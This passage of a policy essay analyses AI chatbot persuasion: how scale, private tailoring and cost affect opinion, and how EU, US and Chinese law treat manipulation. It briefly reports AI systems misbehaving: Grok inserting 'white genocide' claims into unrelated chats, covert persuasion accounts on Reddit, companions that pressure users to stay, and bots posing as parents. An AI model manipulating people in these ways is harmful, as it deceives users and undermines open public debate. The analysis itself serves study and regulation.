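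The objection is to concentrated power, and it applies even if the company never abuses that power. It would largely disappear if the same number of conversations were spread across hundreds of rival systems. Scale matters only because controlling a system gives a company little power if few people use it.

### Persuasion that opponents can't see

When a party runs a television advertisement, its opponents can watch and answer it the same evening. A party's chatbot could privately promise pensioners that their pensions will rise and young workers that pensions will be cut to pay for lower taxes. Neither group would hear the other promise, nor would anyone whose job is to point out the contradiction.

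Replies do work when people hear them. In the experiments on conspiracy theories by Costello and colleagues, later corrections undid the effect of the chatbot's false arguments. The researchers also asked participants to write mock social media posts after their conversations. Hearing the case against a conspiracy theory greatly improved the posts, while hearing the case for it made little difference. Encouragingly, this suggests that false beliefs acquired in private may not spread far in public. If so, however, opponents would also see fewer signs that anything needed correcting.

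Even a single canvasser can make contradictory promises to two voters if the conversations are private and tailored. Privacy and tailoring therefore cause most of the problem, but scale makes it worse. A country can still have a public debate if a few voters hear private lies, but not if most political persuasion moves into private conversations.

### How far would opinion move?

The effect of mass persuasion on average opinion depends on how many people it reaches as well as how far it moves them:

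*change in average opinion = share of people reached × average shift among those reached*

In the contest with human experts, AI's effect was 12.9 points immediately and 1.9 points five to ten months later. The table applies both figures to campaigns that reach 2% and 50% of an electorate.

| Share of voters reached | Change in average opinion months later | Change if everyone has just had the conversation |
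|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.04 points | 0.26 points |
| 50% | 0.95 points | 6.45 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the lasting effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the 0.95 could be anywhere from 0.2 to about 1.7. The last column is unrealistic because no campaign could talk to half the country on the eve of an election, but it shows why timing matters. The calculation also assumes that ordinary voters would respond like people who signed up for a paid study.

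These numbers are points on a scale of agreement with a policy, not shares of the vote, and someone who moves from 30 to 32 still disagrees with the policy. How many votes could change depends on how many of the people who moved were close to undecided. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, one open conversation about a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, moved average opinion by the equivalent of about 12 points on a 100-point scale and changed support for a specific payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Even a changed opinion on a policy may not change a vote for a candidate, because people choose candidates for many other reasons, and some don't vote.

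Opponents can use AI too. Suppose one side reaches 50% of voters and the other reaches 30%, with equally persuasive systems whose effects simply add up. The lasting change in average opinion is 1.9 points times the 20-percentage-point difference in reach, or 0.38 points. If both sides reach the same share, the average doesn't move.

Individual opinions may still move. If each side talks to a different half of the electorate, the average stays the same but the two halves end up 3.8 points further apart. People who hear from both sides might end up better informed. But false claims don't cancel out, because a voter can believe one side's false claim about crime and the other side's false claim about taxes.

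### The price of attention

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated that a chatbot could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. These figures depend heavily on one assumption, though people often quote them as evidence that AI makes persuasion cheap.

The researchers began with an experiment in which a chatbot and a three-minute video were about equally persuasive. About a month later, each had raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents by around 5 percentage points. The researchers then asked 12 experts how much of such an effect would remain if people saw the message as a YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%. At that rate, 2,000 views would produce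 one extra supporter, which would cost $100 at five cents a view.

They didn't reduce the chatbot's effect at all. Each conversation cost between $2.39 and $3.68, depending on how the researchers recruited people. The researchers assumed that one conversation in twenty would win a supporter.

With the median expert's 14%, the advertisement would cost about $7 per supporter. To compete with that, the chatbot would have to be seven to ten times as persuasive as it was in the experiment. If the chatbot's effect also fell to 14%, each supporter would cost between about $340 and $530. Chen and colleagues are open about these assumptions, and their estimate is best read as showing how much the answer depends on them. Their calculation counts someone as a "persuaded voter" if they changed their mind about tuition fees, whether or not they changed their vote.

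Models have improved since then. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But better arguments don't make it much cheaper to get people to talk to a model. In the 2025 study, running the model cost about five cents per conversation, and nearly all the rest of the $3.68 went on advertisements inviting people to talk to it. When the researchers offered a dollar for taking part, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 of them, less than 1%, wrote the chatbot at least two messages.

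A campaign that has to find its audience therefore still pays most of what it did before AI, but a company whose assistant already has an audience can try to persuade it at almost no cost.

### Where are the effects?

Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks the hard part is getting people's attention. Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to experiments, though with some uncertainty.

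Tadepalli has gathered the most evidence for this view. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost badly. Polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas a late swing produced by Republican AI should have made the polls overestimate them. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from 1.7% of them, and only 10 to 20% of those who replied kept texting for an hour or more, which is two or three people per thousand contacted. OpenAI's first report on foreign propaganda operations that used its models covered five operations, none of which had gained a real audience. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

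The election results are weaker evidence than they look. The advertisements were mostly one-way messages, while the impressive experiments used conversations. Nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements. And if a chatbot reached 2% of voters and moved average opinion by 0.04 points, no one could detect the effect in an election where the polls were off by four points. The results count against the idea that AI can already swing elections by large margins, but they can't rule out small effects.

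The response rates are more informative because they directly measure the bottleneck, which is how many people are willing to talk to the chatbot. Together with the results of Chen and colleagues, they suggest that very few people will discuss politics with a stranger's chatbot, even when offered a dollar to do so.

### Hidden, trusted and repeated

Tadepalli asks whether readers have ever seen AI persuade anyone on the internet. But people who run hidden campaigns try to keep their work from being noticed. Even the moderators of the Reddit forum didn't know about the University of Zurich's accounts until the researchers told them.

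Getting people's attention is also a much smaller problem for an assistant they already use. McQue cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and about 42% of those users searched for information with them. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. These insertions were far too crude to go unnoticed, but a company could try something subtler. An assistant can also return to a subject week after week, which could renew an effect that has faded.

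Velez and colleagues tested a hidden, familiar and persistent persuader in an eight-week experiment. Its effect was small, which is the best evidence that these advantages are limited. Participants used the assistant for four weeks before it began to argue about a basic income. They were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, far more contact than any canvasser gets. Yet after five weeks of treatment, only a third of the people assigned to the persuasive version had heard it mention basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics for conversation, which raised the share to 60%.

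When the assistant brought up a basic income, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings got 2.4 times as many of these mentions as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Users rated the persuasive version as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

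A determined company could probably persuade people more effectively than the researchers did. They told their assistant to be restrained and changed only its instructions, without training it to persuade or feeding it biased sources. Their participants also knew they were in a study. A company that pushed harder would be easier to catch, though, and might lose customers.

Political conversations may also reach more people than their share of all conversations suggests. In one week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. If these were spread evenly among users, about a third of people who had ten conversations a week for eight weeks would ask at least one election question. But the questions probably come mostly from people who follow politics closely, whose minds are hardest to change.

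This evidence is less informative about companion chatbots. Burtell and Woodside imagine a virtual girlfriend or boyfriend who asks what the user thought of last night's debate and then gently casts doubt on one candidate. Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot that Microsoft created, had already reached 660 million users by 2020, and its conversations averaged 23 exchanges. An assistant that inserts 54 words about a basic income into a chat about household budgeting is a poor guide to what a companion could do over several years. Experiments haven't yet shown whether persuasion builds up in such relationships.

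### What scale is good for

Small charities can't pay canvassers the £140 an hour that the researchers paid in the contest with human experts. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion could help such charities and grassroots campaigners compete with richer rivals.

The cost of getting people's attention limits these benefits too. In that contest, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21p. People could give no more than £1, so real donations might be larger, but a charity that paid $3.68 to start each conversation would need much larger ones to cover that cost. Charities would probably do better with people who already support them. In the petition experiments, AI increased signing mostly among existing supporters, and a small charity can write to its own mailing list for almost nothing.

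Public information is the clearest case for scale. A health agency can't give every hesitant parent an hour with a doctor, but it could offer all of them a chatbot that answers questions at midnight in their own language. Limiting the number of conversations would unfairly leave some parents with a worse explanation than others. If the answers are accurate, the common source becomes an advantage, because every parent gets a good answer, whichever doctor they have.

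### Duties that grow with the audience

Scale can justify a greater duty to check messages for mistakes, but not a special duty not to lie, because a persuader owes honesty to the first listener as much as to the millionth. A factory that feeds a million people has to test its soup for salmonella, while a home cook doesn't, because one mistake in the factory reaches everyone it feeds. Some laws already attach extra duties to size. For a health agency's chatbot, the duty to check could mean that a clinician reads a few dozen replies before a small trial, while an outside body tests the chatbot thoroughly before a national launch and keeps testing it afterwards.

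Audits suit large general-purpose assistants particularly well. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot can persuade people only through what it writes, so outsiders can regularly send it the same questions and look for changes in its answers. A company that wanted to push users to the left or right on many subjects would have to alter many answers, and that would make the bias easier to find. Auditors would need test accounts with different histories, because an assistant that remembers its users may respond differently to a new account than to one with a long history. Even then, auditors could miss a company that targeted only a few kinds of user.

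Auditors can't easily question a campaign's chatbot that contacts only the voters it chooses. Disclosure would help more here if it went to the public as well as the listener, since labels do little to protect the person in the conversation. If large campaigns had to publish their chatbots' instructions, including the different versions for different groups, opponents and journalists could find the contradictory promises about pensions. Publishing instructions would also expose less private information than publishing conversations.

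The size of an audience is only a rough guide to the danger. A sponsor could stay under any limit on a chatbot's audience by dividing people among a hundred small chatbots, so regulators would have to count everyone the sponsor reaches across all of them. A duty that depends on audience size would also not cover a chatbot that spends a month trying to sway the six members of a planning committee. Those six people need the protection of the ordinary rules against deception and undue pressure, which have to apply from the first conversation.

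## How the law draws the line for AI

The European Union has had a rule against manipulation by AI since 2 February 2025. It applies even to a single conversation with one person, but only if the manipulation causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. American lawmakers have less freedom to make such rules, because the Constitution protects people's right to persuade each other. China has written rules for chatbots that offer companionship.

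### The European ban, element by element

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act covers manipulation in general, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of vulnerable people. Both apply to whoever puts a system on the market and to whoever uses it professionally, including public agencies. To enforce the ban, an authority has to establish all of these elements:

1. Under (a), the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Under (b), it exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
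2. The objective or the effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour.
3. Under (a) only, the system does this by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The result causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or someone else.

The European Commission's 2025 *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission, the EU's executive, interprets these words. The guidelines aren't binding, as Radel-Cormann (2025) notes in *Prohibited AI practices*.

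The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act covered only subliminal techniques, such as images that flash past too quickly to notice. Amendments from the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Without those additions, the ban would hardly matter for chatbots, which work through words that people can read.

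The Commission counts a system as "purposefully manipulative" if it learned manipulative behavior from its training data, even if nobody intended it to. The Commission also expressly rejects any requirement of intent to cause significant harm, although Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) interprets the guidelines as requiring it. The ban covers techniques that people notice but can't resist, as well as hidden ones.

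The Commission wouldn't treat a system as purposefully manipulative if the manipulation is incidental and the developer took suitable precautions. It is similarly lenient about chatbots that make things up by accident, as long as users were properly warned and the chatbot isn't meant for sensitive subjects such as health or elections.

The list of vulnerabilities in (b) is narrower than it looks. It doesn't include loneliness, because anyone can be lonely, so a companion app that exploits lonely users could fall only under (a). Debt can count as a specific economic situation, so people in debt might have a claim if a chatbot exploited it.

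To decide whether a system distorts behaviour, authorities normally consider the average member of the group it targets. When a system tailors its manipulation to one person, they may consider that person instead. This suits cases like that of the nurse who confided in her employer's chatbot.

The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The number of people affected helps determine whether the harm is significant, but the Commission says the effect on each individual must always be material. Taking one extra minute from each of a companion app's million users would therefore probably not count as significant harm, unless it happened often enough for the effects on the same people to build up.

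### Persuasion, advertising and medicine

The Commission contrasts manipulation with "lawful persuasion", which may appeal to emotion as well as reason. A lawful persuader is open about what the system is for, gives accurate and relevant information, and leaves people able to weigh it. Few human campaigns would fully meet this standard, but falling short of it isn't illegal in itself, since an authority would still have to prove every element of the ban.

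Advertising is not inherently manipulative, and a company may use AI to match advertisements to people's preferences. But the Commission considers it manipulation when a system secretly reads shoppers' emotions and offers them higher prices at the moment they are most likely to buy. Doctors may even use subliminal techniques to treat a mental illness, provided they follow medical standards and have the patient's explicit consent.

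Two of the Commission's health examples show that whether a manipulative chatbot is legal depends heavily on harm. A therapeutic chatbot may use subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the benefits outweigh it. Another chatbot, meant to improve wellbeing, exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes them into dangerous habits, such as exercising hard without rest or water. It is forbidden, even if the developer meant well, if the developer took no suitable precautions and some users could be expected to follow the advice and have a heart attack.

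The permitted example is hard to reconcile with the rule for doctors. Subliminal messages are about the clearest case of manipulation, and the Commission doesn't say the smokers agreed to them. Like Anna's guilt trip, they are allowed because they do people good.

### Enforcement so far

National authorities enforce Article 5 and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. No authority appears to have announced a fine under either manipulation ban.

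The Commission itself supervises general-purpose models, the kind that underlie most chatbots. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the first test of the rules concerned incidents at AI labs, not manipulation.

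Older laws have led to penalties sooner. In 2025 Italy's privacy regulator fined the company behind the companion app Replika €5 million for mishandling personal data and failing to check users' ages, not for manipulation.

### What the harm requirement leaves out

Article 5 does not count process harm, the wrong done by the method itself. It is also poorly suited to election manipulation, because a chatbot that tricks someone into switching their vote may cause that person no physical, psychological or financial harm. The Commission allows for wider harm to society, but mainly as something that can compound the other kinds.

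The law could instead ban manipulative techniques regardless of their results. An inspector can find a false identity or an invented deadline in a transcript before anyone gets hurt, whereas harm may take years to appear and be almost impossible to trace to a private conversation. European law already has such rules. Broadcasters may not use subliminal advertising, and consumer law does not require significant harm. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes an addition to Article 5 itself, in force since 2 December 2026. It bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and it does not require separate proof that an image caused significant harm.

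But "manipulative" is much vaguer than "without consent". In Google DeepMind's tests, experts and ordinary raters disagreed about borderline messages. A company that faces a fine of 7% of its turnover should be able to tell in advance what is forbidden. A ban on technique alone could also forbid harmless uses, such as sending staff fake phishing emails to train them. And if the ban used a list of techniques like Google DeepMind's, it wouldn't cover the misleading selection of true facts.

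These objections apply to a general ban on manipulation, but much less to a short list of specific deceits, such as a bot pretending to be somebody's mother. Legislators could ban those deceits outright, with smaller fines, and keep the harm requirement for manipulation that is harder to define.

### Free speech in the United States

American courts protect political speech more strongly than any other kind. If a law restricts it because of its content, the government must usually show that it has a compelling reason and that the law restricts no more speech than necessary. Speech doesn't lose protection just because it is false. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and in August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election content.

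Persuasiveness is an even weaker reason to restrict speech. Vermont restricted drug companies' use of pharmacy records to tailor sales pitches to individual doctors. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down the law, writing that a state may not silence speech because it "finds expression too persuasive". A company can limit how persuasive its own models may become, but this ruling would be an obstacle to a legislature that tried to impose such a limit.

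Legislatures can regulate commercial speech more freely. The Constitution doesn't protect misleading advertisements, and a state can restrict truthful ones if the restriction directly serves a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary. States can also require factual disclosures, within the limits that the cigarette cases tested. Outside commerce, they can punish fraud, defamation and incitement to imminent violence. The Supreme Court has also said that they may forbid messages intended to mislead voters about voting procedures. A campaign that deliberately had its chatbot give voters the wrong polling date could therefore face penalties, but it would probably not be punished for a chatbot that misdescribed a tax plan.

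Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it did, at an early stage of a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after becoming attached to one of the company's chatbots. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court decided the question. Even if a chatbot has no speech rights, the people who write its instructions and the people who want to hear its output do.

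### State laws on chatbots

The IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* notes that American state legislatures have passed laws on disclosure and user safety similar to China's. Several apply to companion chatbots or to manipulation:

- New York's law took effect in November 2025. Companion apps must respond to signs of suicidal thoughts, and must tell users at the start and at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human.
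- California's took effect in January 2026. Companies must disclose that a companion is an AI if a reasonable person might be fooled, and must remind users they know to be children to take a break every three hours. Users harmed by a violation can sue.
- Texas has banned AI systems since January 2026 if someone develops or deploys them with the intention of encouraging self-harm, violence or crime. The section is called "Manipulation of Human Behavior".
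- Utah has regulated mental health chatbots since May 2025. They must label advertisements, and companies may not use what a user tells the chatbot to choose or customise advertisements for other products.

Most of these rules concern disclosure, emergencies or crime, where laws are easier to defend constitutionally. An earlier version of the California bill would also have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people chatting, but legislators removed that provision. Only Utah's advertising rule addresses persuasion itself, by barring companies from basing sales pitches on weaknesses that users have confided.

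### China's rules for companions

China's measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. Five government bodies had published them in April, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The measures cover services that offer sustained emotional interaction, and they exclude customer service, education and work assistants unless those assistants offer it too.

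China's rules on humanlike AI services forbid using emotional manipulation to induce users to make unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful rights and interests, according to the Chinese news report *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026). They also forbid flattering users excessively or making them emotionally dependent, to the detriment of their real relationships. Unlike in Europe, the harm doesn't have to be "significant". Companies also may not make psychological control or dependence an aim of the service, according to the Hong Kong news agency report *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (香港中通社, 2026).

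Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) explains that platforms must also remind people after two hours of continuous use and step in when someone is in extreme distress. Chen's *Are we human?* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable customised human-like agents before the rules took effect.

These measures go further than Europe's against AI companions that beg users not to leave. But the same list also forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. A government that can ban manipulation in broad terms can usually also ban arguments against itself, which is the danger American courts are guarding against.

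### The EU's Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. The proposal isn't law, and neither the European Parliament nor the member states' governments had taken a position when it appeared. Companies would have 12 months to comply after the act entered into force.

Article 10 would forbid traders from designing or running online interfaces in ways likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers". EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that a similar rule already applies to online platforms, but this one would cover every trader with an online interface. A blacklist would name designs that are always unfair, and the Commission could add to it without a new law. Nobody would have to prove significant harm. It is less clear whether the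 ban covers everything a chatbot writes or mainly the buttons and menus around it.

Two smaller changes would matter a good deal for companion apps. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that the draft counts continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. Consumer law could then apply when a companion begs a user to stay another minute, as well as when it begs for money. The draft also recognises that people can be vulnerable because of personal circumstances grave enough to impair their judgement, which could include a recent bereavement.

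The Commission's impact assessment favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the Commission left it out of the draft. The draft forbids advertisers to target people by profiling only when they know with reasonable certainty that the person is a minor, or when they use sensitive data such as health records. The Czech trade journalist Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, lists AI shopping agents among the draft's subjects, while Sibony and colleagues leave AI agents for later analysis.

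### When size creates duties

A service's size can trigger duties elsewhere in European law, though it doesn't decide whether Article 5 applies. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, can be designated as "very large". Its owner must then assess and reduce the risks it poses to society, including the risk that others will use it to manipulate people. ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025, but a chatbot isn't clearly a platform or a search engine.

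The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate other models, based partly on how many users they have. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The EU code of practice explains how to do this and includes harmful manipulation among the risks it covers.

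The computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to how persuasive it is. In Hackenburg and colleagues' *Science* study, training with ten times as much computing power made less difference to persuasion than telling a model to use facts and evidence. Computing power also doesn't measure how many people talk to a model, so a small model that millions of people confide in could fall below the threshold for the presumption.

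A service's reach can also affect who enforces the law and what the service must do. Under the Digital Fairness Act, the Commission could take over cases that affect consumers across much of the EU and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. In China, a draft of the rules on AI companions would have required a security assessment from any service with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, and the final measures also provide for security assessments.

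European law on political campaigns relies more on consent than on size. A 2024 regulation lets campaigns target online advertisements only with personal data that people provided themselves, and only with their explicit consent. It also bans profiling based on sensitive data, including political opinions. These rules would make it harder for campaigns to send contradictory promises to pensioners and young workers, at least through paid advertising.

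### The regimes compared

| Regime | Technique | Intent needed? | Effect on the person | Harm | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive | No | Distorted behaviour and an impaired decision | Significant, actual or likely | No minimum, but wide reach makes harm more significant |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Exploiting age, disability or a social or economic situation | No | Distorted behaviour | Significant, actual or likely | The same |
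| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Deceptive or manipulative interfaces | No | Likely deception, manipulation or distorted economic behaviour | None required | The Commission can enforce in EU-wide cases |
| US federal consumer law | Deceptive or unfair commercial practices | No | For deception, likely to affect a reasonable person's choice | Substantial injury, for unfairness only | Small losses to many people can add up |
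| New York and California companion laws | Failing to disclose AI or prepare for crises | No | In California, disclosure depends on whether a reasonable person might be fooled | None required | No minimum |
| Texas | Any | Yes | None required | The aim must be self-harm, violence or crime | No minimum |
| China's companion measures | Emotional manipulation, among others | Not stated | An unreasonable decision | Damage to the user's rights and interests | Security assessments |

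### The vaccination conversation in court

Version A, with its balanced facts, is lawful everywhere.

Version B gives only true facts that favour the vaccine. The European Commission accepts, following the EU's highest court, that accurate information can be misleading, so B could count as deceptive. But an approved vaccine is very unlikely to cause a child significant harm, so Article 5 would rarely apply. It might apply to a bot that hid the fact that the HPV vaccine Gardasil 9 is unsuitable for children with a severe yeast allergy. Consumer law and the rules on advertising medicines would be stricter with the manufacturer, but they mostly don't apply to a health agency. In the United States, the free-speech clause doesn't limit what the government says on its own behalf.

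Version C, the frightening true story, is also usually lawful under Article 5. If the manufacturer's bot told the story only to parents who had mentioned a sister's death, the Digital Fairness Act might treat those parents as vulnerable. American law would probably protect the story unless it misled parents about the risk.

Version D shows the gap in the European ban most clearly. A bot that poses as another parent is using a deceptive technique, but if the parent it talks to agrees to a safe vaccine, nobody suffers significant harm and Article 5 doesn't apply. Another part of the AI Act does apply. It requires chatbots to be designed so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious, and a bot that discloses this can't easily pose as a parent. The manufacturer would also break the consumer rule against posing as a customer. A 2019 California law forbids using a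 bot to deceive people about its identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. It would cover a manufacturer selling the vaccine, but probably not an agency giving it away.

Suppose an opponent of vaccination uses the same technique as in version D, running a bot that poses as a mother and tells parents that the vaccine ruined her daughter's health. This bot could leave a child without protection against cancer. Article 5 would forbid the bot if an authority could show that such harm was reasonably likely. California's 2019 law would probably not apply, because the opponent is neither selling anything nor seeking votes. A new state law against the bot's false claims about vaccines would face a difficult constitutional challenge.
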